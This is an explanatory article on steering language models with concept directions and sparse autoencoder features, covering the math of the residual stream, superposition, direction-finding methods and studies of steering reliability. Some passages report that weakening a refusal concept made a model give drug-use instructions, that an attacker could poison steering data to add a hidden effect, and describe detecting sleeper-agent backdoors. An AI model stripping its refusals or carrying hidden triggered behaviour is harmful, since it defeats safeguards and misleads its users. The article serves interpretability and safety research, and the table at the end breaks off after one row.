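# Limits of steering language models with concept directions and sparse autoencoder features

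## Concepts, directions, features and steering

Steering a language model means changing the numbers it computes internally as it runs in order to change its output, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. Researchers look for where the model represents a concept, such as politeness, French or the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthen or weaken that representation. The technique comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers use it as a lightweight way to control a model and to test whether they understand its internals.

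There are two main ways to find a direction or feature to amplify. Some methods start with labelled examples of a chosen concept and compute one vector from them. Others train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal states into a large dictionary of features without using labels, and people then work out what each feature stands for.

### Activations and the residual stream

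A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation. The list's length $d$ is the same at every layer, often a few thousand.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the activation. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

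$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention module $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ brings in information from other tokens. $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ then processes each token separately, taking as input $h'_\ell$, the activation after the attention output has been added. The activation at any layer is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. It makes steering simple because a vector added at layer 15 stays in the sum and becomes part of the input to later layers.

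In these models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the text before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" cannot distinguish the two meanings, because the words that clarify which one is meant come later. A method for finding a concept therefore has to use the right token as well as the right layer.

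The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this for the similar case of word embeddings: one could multiply the embeddings by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that follow, and have exactly the same model. This is why people looking for a concept in the residual stream look for a direction, which is a particular combination of all the coordinates.

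### Concepts as directions

A concept, in the sense that Barez and colleagues give the word, is a distinct unit of information that stays recognisable across different contexts. It may match a human category such as "dog" or "words of praise", but it need not. The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that models encode many concepts as directions that add together:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

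Each $\phi_i$ is the direction for one concept, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. In the best-known example, from word embeddings that predate today's models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". If the hypothesis holds for a concept, a single vector is enough to measure the concept by taking a dot product with the activation and to change it by adding the vector to the activation.

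Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which all concepts are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Known exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, count against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is one of the concepts that are not directions. Even the word-embedding arithmetic is fragile. GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

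Whether researchers find a linear representation can depend on which concept they test. A network trained on the moves of the board game Othello represents the board linearly in terms of "my piece" and "your piece", and a direction separating the two reached 99% accuracy. Researchers had first looked for a direction separating black pieces from white ones, which reached only 62–75% and looked like evidence against a linear representation. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is testable only when it names the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. If steering with a direction works at layer 15 of one model, that is therefore weak evidence that it will work at layer 25, and even weaker evidence that it will work in another model.

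### More concepts than dimensions

An activation with $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Models seem to have many more than $d$ concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that they store the extra ones along directions that are almost at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network that had to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present at once, the network stored the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. It also stored additional concepts, in overlapping directions, when each concept was rarely present. Overlapping concepts interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference stays low when concepts are rare, because two overlapping concepts seldom occur together,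 and a nonlinear step with a negative offset can remove the small false readings that remain.

A layer can store many more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study how many dimensions a layer needs to hold $m$ concepts, of which at most $k$ are active at a time, if a dot product must recover each one to within an error $\epsilon$. They prove that, for a fixed $\epsilon$, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough. This works because if each pair of directions overlaps by less than $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active concepts together contribute less than $\epsilon$ of noise. For a fixed $k$, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because $m$ appears only inside the logarithm. Increasing the number active at once requires many more dimensions,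 because the bound grows with the square of $k$. Garg and colleagues also prove that linear decoding needs at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ dimensions, whereas about $k \log\frac{m}{k}$ are enough for a nonlinear decoder.

These results assume that concepts stay within a normal range of strength, which steering often exceeds. An overlap of 0.02 between two directions hardly matters when the first concept is active at strength 1. At strength 100, it shifts the reading along the second direction by 2, which may be more than that reading ever moves on ordinary text. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that single neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts for other reasons. If the hypothesis is right, though, any steering vector will normally cause some interference.

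### Directions from labels, features from a dictionary

In the supervised method, researchers choose a concept, collect texts that show it and texts that do not, and record the model's activations on both sets. They then compute a vector that separates the two sets of activations, for instance by subtracting one average from the other (difference-in-means). This vector is a direction, and it takes its name from the concept chosen at the start.

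A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no concept at all. It takes in an activation $h$ and tries to rebuild it from a few entries of a dictionary with $F$ entries, where $F$ is much larger than $d$. Its encoder computes a level for each entry:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

The vector $e_i$ and the number $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder then adds up the entries in proportion to their levels:

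$$\hat h = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder vector of entry $i$, $c$ is a learned constant vector and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. One dictionary entry, with its level $z_i$ and its decoder vector $w_i$, is a feature. (Many papers also use "feature" for what is here called a concept, which causes a good deal of confusion.) Training minimises the average, over a large number of activations, of

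$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i \|w_i\|_2$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most levels end up at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, used this form. Without the factor $\|w_i\|_2$, the length of the decoder vector, training could lower the penalty by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $w_i$ long, without making anything sparser. Other designs penalise the number of active features instead of their levels, or keep only the $k$ largest levels.

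Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries may therefore miss up to 35% of the variance, which matters when intervening on the activations.

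A trained feature has only a number, so researchers name it by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The strongest activations of feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on other bridges and monuments. A name chosen this way describes what activates the feature, so the effect of turning the feature up has to be tested separately. The unsupervised route has an advantage where the right concept is not obvious. *Scaling Monosemanticity* remarks that in the Othello case, a dictionary would not have started by assuming that the pieces are black and white.

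### Adding and clamping

The simplest intervention replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

where $w$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept. The vector can be a direction from labelled examples or the decoder vector of a feature.

Take two concepts that Garg and colleagues use as an illustration, "cat" and "happy", and suppose that a model with only two dimensions writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). The two vectors overlap. The model can still tell the concepts apart if its later layers read "cat" with the vector (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25), because each of these gives 1 on its own concept and 0 on the other. An activation of (2, 0) then contains 2 units of "cat" and no "happy". Adding 5 units of "happy" gives

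$$(2, 0) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)$$

The later layers now read 5 for "happy" and still read 2 for "cat".

Clamping sets an SAE feature's level to a fixed value, whatever it was before. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the procedure, which follows Anthropic's. It runs the encoder and decoder and keeps the reconstruction error $r = h - \hat h$. It then replaces the chosen feature's level $z_f$ with $\alpha$ and leaves the other levels unchanged. Finally, it decodes again, adds $r$ back, and passes the result to the rest of the model.

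A small example dictionary has three features in two dimensions, with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The encoder uses the same three vectors with an offset $b_i$ of −1, and $c$ is zero. The activation (2, 1) gives feature levels of 1, 1 and 0, so the reconstruction is (1.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.4, 0.2). If the middle feature is clamped to 5, the decoder produces (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4), and adding the error back gives a new activation of (4.4, 4.2). Without the error term, the model would receive (1.6, 0.8) instead of (2, 1) even with no steering.

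Since the decoder only adds vectors together, the whole procedure comes down to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,w_f$$

Clamping a feature adds its direction with a strength that varies from token to token, whereas plain addition moves every activation by the same amount. Clamping moves the activation by the full $\alpha w_f$ where the feature is off and by less where it is already active. Clamping to zero removes the feature's contribution.

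In the toy dictionary, the procedure held the third feature's level at 0. But when the encoder is run on the new activation, (4.4, 4.2), it gives that feature a level of 3.2, because the feature's vector overlaps with the clamped one. Later layers receive the activation, not the list of levels, so they may well respond to the third feature too.

### Reading, causing and controlling selectively

Steering took its present form in 2023 and 2024. In 2023, Turner and colleagues published activation addition, which Lee and colleagues report shifted text from negative to positive sentiment and made it less toxic. That year, Zou and colleagues also introduced the term "representation engineering" for the wider practice of reading and controlling models through directions. In May 2024, Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal level, and Claude began describing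 itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a version online for 24 hours. When users asked that version how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

A demonstration like this can seem to prove more than it does if three claims are confused: that the concept can be read from the activations, that changing the representation changes the output, and that the intervention changes what it was meant to change and nothing else. The third claim is much harder to establish than the other two.

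Reading is the weakest of these. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built it in 2024 by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. In one example, both sets asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, but the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The detector separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, but its makers suggested that many directions would do so because the two kinds of activation lie so far apart. The detector can still serve as an alarm, but its accuracy gives no reason to think that the model uses this particular direction to produce the behaviour.

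Showing causation requires an intervention. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on many kinds of programming errors. When the researchers clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that the feature influences how the model handles errors, but it does not show that the feature is the model's only representation of them. Barez and colleagues also warn that an intervention can work by disturbing several features at once or through an unintended route.

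A vector can read a concept perfectly and strengthen it when added to an activation, yet not be selective, because it also changes unrelated concepts. For example, the vector (0, 1.25) reads "happy" perfectly, so someone might reasonably steer with it. Adding four times this vector to the activation (2, 0) gives (2, 5), which raises the reading for "happy" to 6.25 as intended but also lowers the reading for "cat" from 2 to −1.75. Garg and colleagues stress that two concepts stay separate when the vector that writes one is nearly at right angles to the vector that reads the other. Testing how well a vector reads a concept does not check this.

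The Golden Gate demonstration easily met the causal standard. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* called it a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and it did target only one of the millions of features in the dictionary. But its effect on behaviour was very broad. Anthropic reported that most replies began to mention the bridge, whether or not it was relevant.

Some concepts are harder to identify and steer than others. A concept may be spread over many features, so increasing any one of them changes only part of it. A model may rely on a distinction that people have no word for, so nobody knows what examples to collect or how to label the feature. A concept may also be so entangled with other behaviour that no available vector can steer it without changing that behaviour too.

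## Finding a direction from labelled examples

To find a direction from labelled examples, researchers must choose what the examples contain, which layer and token to record activations from, and how to compute the vector. A poor choice on any of these can make a concept look impossible to steer.

### From examples to a tested vector

Many studies use contrastive activation addition, a method Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applies it to multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes. One set tests for short-sightedness, with questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 after a week. Braun makes two copies of each question, ends one with the letter of the short-sighted answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer, and runs both through Meta's open model Llama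 2-7B-Chat. The copies are identical up to the final letter, so their activations can differ only from that letter on. Braun records the activation at that letter, after layer 13 of 32, and subtracts the patient copy's activation from the short-sighted copy's. The steering vector is the average of these differences over 250 questions.

Layer 13 came from an earlier search in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which tried every layer on questions set aside for validation. The best layer was nearly the same for many datasets: layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, a larger open model from Alibaba.

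For the test, Braun takes 500 other questions, leaves the answer blank and measures how strongly the model leans towards the answer that shows the trait:

$$m(x) = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ is the answer that shows the trait and $y^-$ is the other answer. A token's logit is the score the model gives it before turning the scores into probabilities. The effect of steering on a question is $m(x)$ with steering minus $m(x)$ without it. Tan and colleagues repeat the measurement at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line to the results and call its slope the steerability.

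This test is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only a single token. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) test longer answers in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods. They steer a model while it responds to ordinary instructions, and a second language model grades each response for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half, so that tuning on the test instructions doesn't inflate the scores.

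### Difference-in-means and confounded examples

Written as a formula, difference-in-means is

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h$$

$H^+$ holds the activations for the positive examples, which have the concept, and $H^-$ holds those for the negative examples, which don't. Anything that is the same on average in both sets cancels out, so the vector keeps every average difference between them, including differences unrelated to the concept.

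Suppose a model has two dimensions, politeness adds (2, 0) to the activation, and a bulleted list adds (0, 3). A researcher collects polite texts that are all lists and rude texts that are all prose. The polite lists lie at (2, 3) and the rude prose at (0, 0), so difference-in-means gives (2, 3), which points more towards lists than towards politeness. Adding this vector to the activation for rude prose would produce a polite list. Testing it on held-out examples from the same source would not reveal the problem, because it separates polite lists from rude prose perfectly.

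The confound shrinks as the two sets become more similar in format. If a share $p^+$ of the polite texts and a share $p^-$ of the rude ones are lists, the vector is $(2,\ 3(p^+ - p^-))$. With shares of 80% and 20%, it is (2, 1.8). Including every text in both formats removes the confound. The polite texts then lie at (2, 0) and (2, 3) and average (2, 1.5), while the rude ones lie at (0, 0) and (0, 3) and average (0, 1.5). The difference is (2, 0), which reflects only politeness.

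Balancing works this well only because the effects of politeness and format add together in the example. If polite lists lay at (2, 5), perhaps because the model lays out polite lists differently, the balanced vector would be (2, 1). Balanced pairs remove the separate effect of format, but not an effect that appears only when format and concept occur together.

Real datasets have confounds that are harder to spot. For each concept in AXBENCH, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes 72 responses that contain the concept, and the model that Wu and colleagues intend to steer writes 72 that don't. The two sets therefore differ in author as well as in concept. They can also differ in subject. For a programming concept, the positive examples answer coding instructions, but only 15% of the negative examples do.

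In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) ask a model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". In half of the prompts, they first tell the model to play someone with a certain trait, such as a fear of marriage. These prompts are longer than the others, and only they include a role to play. Davarmanesh and colleagues note that a token's position can itself make activations differ. The other half would be a closer match if it included an equally long instruction to play someone without the fear.

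### Principal components, probes and trained vectors

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Linear artificial tomography, a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies it to differences between activations. In the version that Wu and colleagues test, the method splits all the activations, positive and negative together, into random pairs. It scales the difference within each pair to length 1, which gives vectors $\delta_j$, and finds

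$$w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_j (w\cdot\delta_j)^2$$

The square makes the sign of each difference irrelevant, so this step uses no labels. It finds the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation in the data. In the balanced example above, lists differ from prose by 3 and polite texts from rude ones by only 2, so the result is (0, 1), the direction for lists. Pairing each polite text with a rude one in the same format would fix this, because the format would cancel within each pair.

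The method also doesn't determine whether $w$ or $-w$ points toward more politeness, since both fit equally well. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign for which readings along the vector correlate positively with the labels. It also scales the vectors from all methods to length 1. This makes steering strengths easier to compare but discards the length of the difference-in-means vector, which is the distance between the means of the two sets.

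A linear probe is a classifier that learns a vector $w$ for predicting the label from the activation. It estimates the probability that an example is positive as $\sigma(w\cdot h)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts $w$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Linear discriminant analysis, which Braun also tries, has an explicit formula:

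$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the averages of the two sets, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix that describes how activations spread around them. Both methods are meant to find the direction that best separates the examples, which may be a bad direction for steering.

To see why, let the second dimension stand for formality instead of lists. Polite texts average 2 more than rude ones on the first dimension and the same on the second. Within each set, both dimensions have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so more formal texts also tend to score higher on the first dimension. Difference-in-means gives (2, 0). The discriminant formula gives a multiple of (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the formality reading removes much of the noise from the politeness reading. One measure of how well a direction separates two sets is

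$$d' = \frac{|\text{difference between the average readings}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\mathrm{var}^+ + \mathrm{var}^-)}}$$

where $\mathrm{var}^+$ and $\mathrm{var}^-$ are the variances of the readings in the two sets. It is 2 along (1, 0) and 3.3 along (1, −0.8), so the second vector is a much better detector. But adding it to an activation lowers formality by 0.8 for every unit of politeness. Subtracting the formality reading is harmless in a detector, whereas an intervention that does the same makes the text less formal.

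In one dataset where Braun found that steering worked badly, the positive and negative activations overlapped heavily along the difference-in-means vector, but linear discriminant analysis found a direction that separated them completely. This separation is unsurprising because Braun looked at the same 1,000 activations used to fit the direction, and each has 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

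The remaining methods skip classification and train a vector for its effect on the output. A supervised steering vector is the $w$ that makes the positive responses most probable when it is added to every token's activation:

$$\max_w \sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\ h_i \leftarrow h_i + w\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The model's weights stay fixed. The objective contains no negative examples, so if all the positive responses are lists, the trained vector will make the model produce lists.

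Rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu and colleagues introduced with AXBENCH, trains one vector to detect the concept and to produce it. It first reads the concept on every token, as $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i\cdot w)$. It then uses the average of the $k$ highest readings as the steering strength for the whole text:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac1k \sum_{j\in \mathrm{top}\,k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

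Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\ h') + \lambda \sum_{i\notin \mathrm{top}\,k} |a_i|$$

The first term improves steering by making the desired responses more probable. The second improves detection by pushing readings on all other tokens towards zero. After training, the user chooses a strength and adds the vector as usual. Of the vector methods in AXBENCH, only ReFT-r1 came close to prompting and fine-tuning. But it has to use one vector for both steering and detection, and in the formality example no single vector is best at both.

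### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. In 2024, Tan and colleagues also measured the effect on individual prompts, using 40 datasets on personality, sycophancy and attitudes relevant to AI risk. The effect varied widely within every dataset, and for some prompts, steering towards a trait made the model less likely to choose the answer that showed it. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the prompts. Steering had little average effect on some traits.

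Biases towards particular answers, such as "B" or "Yes", explained a large part of the variation in steering between prompts in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters so that A and B each stood for the trait half the time, which keeps the letter out of the average difference. Steering still worked much better when the trait's answer had a particular letter, which was B in a dataset on accepting correction and A in one on self-awareness. On yes-or-no questions, steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than steering towards "No". The model's response to a vector can therefore depend on the letter even when a balanced dataset has kept letter bias out of the vector itself.

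Tan and colleagues also found that a vector from plain prompts often still worked when an instruction encouraged or discouraged the trait, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred best between settings in which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not already show.

Braun studied why steering works much better for some traits than others, using 36 of these datasets and Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Two measurements of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work well on.

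One predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If one pair's difference is (1, 2) and another's is (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each. Braun's other predictor is $d'$ along the steering vector. Where steering worked well, the positive and negative activations formed two tight, separate clusters along this line, and where it worked badly, they overlapped. Higher values of both predictors correlated with larger average effects and with fewer questions moving the wrong way.

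Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the trait. To test whether the training prompts had instead failed to bring out the trait, Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. For the same trait, vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, and no kind of prompt was consistently best. This supports Braun's conclusion, since better prompts should have made steering work for at least some of the failing traits.

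In the same experiment, prompts with an instruction or worked examples gave much higher directional agreement between pairs but did not steer any better. This is probably because the same instruction appears in every example and shifts every activation in a similar way, which raises agreement even if the shift has little to do with the trait. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing traits under one prompt format, but it is a poor guide for choosing the format. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter version of this work, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) note that the results come from one model, multiple-choice questions and one steering method. They also warn that vectors from only 5 to 30 random examples vary too much for a meaningful comparison between prompt types.

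### Errors in the examples

Bad labels are another possible cause of unreliable vectors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the data for six behaviours in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used 800 pairs for training and 200 for testing. Steering mostly still worked when up to 10–20% of the pairs were corrupted, but corrupting more could change the results dramatically.

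Simple arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Suppose that the clean steering vector is $s$ and that someone swaps the positive and negative labels in a random share $p$ of the pairs. Those pairs now contribute $-s$ on average instead of $s$, so the result is

$$(1-p)\,s - p\,s = (1-2p)\,s$$

Swapping 20% of the labels leaves the vector's direction unchanged but reduces it to 60% of its original length, and swapping 40% reduces it to 20%. Anderson and colleagues saw this pattern, with the vector much shorter and its direction only slightly changed. They had kept the steering strength fixed at the best value for clean data, and suggest that retuning it would remove almost all of the damage. Replacing pairs with random sentences had an even milder effect, also mainly on the length.

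Examples of some other behaviour do more harm, because they all shift the vector in the same direction. If the other behaviour has the vector $t$, the result is $(1-p)s + pt$, which points partly towards $t$. An attacker who can edit the training examples could use this to add a hidden second effect. When Anderson and colleagues mixed in examples of a behaviour whose vector pointed roughly the opposite way, steering towards the intended behaviour got worse and the model shifted towards the injected behaviour.

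Anderson and colleagues had some success replacing the ordinary average with one that resists outliers. The Lee–Valiant estimator finds the centre of the data, gives less weight to points far from it, and averages again. With mislabelled pairs, it nearly restored the performance obtained from clean data, except at very high rates of corruption. It also helped against injected behaviours that pointed the opposite way from the intended one. It was less dependable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one, because the two sets of activations overlap and the estimator may discard good examples. Most other robust averages they tried did not help.

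Anderson and colleagues chose behaviours that steer well with clean data, so their results do not show how much corrupted data it takes to make a weak vector fail. The results make it unlikely, though, that a few wrong labels explain why so many traits steer badly. One of their six behaviours, short-sightedness, was among the less steerable traits in Tan and colleagues' experiments but steered strongly on average in all three of these newer models. The choice of model may therefore matter more than Tan and colleagues' comparison of two models suggested.

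### The same method on other models

A larger comparison also found big differences between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and DoLa on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The papers that introduced these methods had each used only a handful of models. Function vectors and task vectors both start from prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The function-vector method averages the outputs of certain attention heads on these prompts and adds the result to the activation for a new prompt. The task-vector method copies an activation from such a prompt into the new one. DoLa, which adds no vector, compares the next-word predictions from an early layer with those from the last layer and favours words that gain probability in between.

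Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. *Steering off Course* concludes that all three methods are "extremely brittle across models and tasks" and rest on flawed assumptions about how models work. None of the three computes a direction from contrasting examples, so these results are only indirect evidence about difference-in-means.

### Recursive Feature Machines

The most impressive results with labelled examples come from Radhakrishnan, Belkin and colleagues (*Science*, February 2026). They looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, areas of expertise, attachments to places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. To find the concept "conspiracy theorist", for example, the team would use 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that are not, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

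Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, begins with a nonlinear predictor $f$. This predictor estimates the label of an activation from the labels of similar activations in the training set, a technique called kernel ridge regression. The method then asks which changes to an activation would change the prediction most. It computes the gradient $\nabla f$ at each of the $n$ training activations and averages the products

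$$M = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

Next, it refits the predictor with a new measure of similarity that gives more weight to differences along the directions that $M$ emphasises. It repeats these steps several times and keeps the best predictor. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of that predictor's $M$, the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive on average.

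If $f$ were linear, its gradient would be the same vector $w$ everywhere, and the method would return the direction of an ordinary linear probe. A nonlinear $f$ can also use patterns that no single linear boundary captures. Unlike principal component analysis, the method ignores large variations unrelated to the label. For example, if politeness is balanced across lists and prose, the prediction does not depend on format, so neither does the vector. Confounded examples are still a problem because the predictor will use format if it helps predict the label.

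The team computes a separate vector for each layer and adds vectors at nearly all layers at once. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these are layers 2 to 32, according to Davarmanesh and colleagues. Because each addition stays in the residual stream, small additions at every layer can add up to a large change by the last layer. To detect a concept instead of steering with it, the team feeds the readings from all layers into a second predictor.

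UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Steering worked in several languages, including Chinese and Hindi, and improved the translation of computer programs from Python to C++. Weakening the concept of refusal made a model give instructions for using cocaine. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the team could not test closed models such as Claude.

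A follow-up by Davarmanesh and colleagues, including Radhakrishnan, shows how much depended on the token at which activations were recorded. The original method used a fixed token near the end of the prompt. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried four neighbouring tokens there on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 512 concepts. These tokens belong to the fixed text that introduces the model's reply: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break.

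| Token used | Fears steered | Moods steered | Average over the five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker (original method) | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen separately at each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Someone who tested only the closing marker might have concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears. At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token with the largest attention weight on the instruction that introduces the concept. Attention weights determine how much information a token takes in from earlier ones.

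They also replace the yes-or-no labels with this amount of attention. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but ordinary labels are the same for both prompts. With both changes, the method steered about 95% of the 512 concepts. This complicates Braun's conclusion, because a failed attempt at one token is weak evidence that a trait lacks a good direction, although some traits may lack one. Braun's seven prompt types changed the token only between the end of the question and the answer itself, and all used layer 13.

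The 95% figure also measures success at expressing the concept, not whether the steered model still gets facts right or keeps its other abilities. In one of the team's demonstrations, a model steered towards conspiracy thinking said that the COVID vaccine was poisonous. A test for the concept would count this as a success, but someone who wanted only the tone of a conspiracy theorist would call it a side effect. The improvement in code translation shows that steering can help with the task it targets, but we need tests on unrelated tasks to find out what else has changed.

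## Choosing a feature from a sparse autoencoder

A trained sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands of unnamed features or more, and steering with it requires finding one that produces the wanted behaviour. Users usually start with an autoencoder trained on the model and layer they want to steer, shortlist features that are active on relevant text, and read or generate a label for each. They then turn the most promising features up or down to see how the model responds.

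### Candidates and automatic labels

The website Neuronpedia hosts a dictionary of 32,768 features for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or about a million features in total. A user can search the feature labels for a word, or run texts with and without the concept through the encoder and rank the features by how much more active they are on the texts that have it.

A sparse autoencoder can have a million features, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model writes the labels. It receives passages on which a feature is active and writes a short label describing what they have in common. To check the label, a model uses only that label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

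Every step of this procedure concerns the model's input, so a label can get a perfect score even if turning the feature up does nothing useful. Suppose a feature is active at level 1 on the word "peanut" and at level 0 on every other word. The label "the word 'peanut'" predicts its activity perfectly. Now suppose the model chooses the next word from three candidates, and its later layers turn a feature level of $z$ into a score of $6z$ for "butter", 0 for "peanut" and 3 for "the". On a neutral prompt, where $z=0$, the probabilities are 4.5% for "butter", 4.5% for "peanut" and 91% for "the". Clamping the feature to 1 raises "butter" to 95% and lowers "peanut" to 0.2% and "the" to 5%.

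A user who steered with this feature to get more text about peanuts has made the word "peanut" almost twenty times less likely. The feature influences the output, but it indicates that the last word was "peanut", so it promotes the usual next word, "butter".

### Labels that fail on real features

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results from *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using the public dictionaries and their automatic labels. The basic demonstration worked. Several other features did not match their labels:

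| Label | Text that activated the feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Coffee words in English, German and Japanese | Turned up, it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee |
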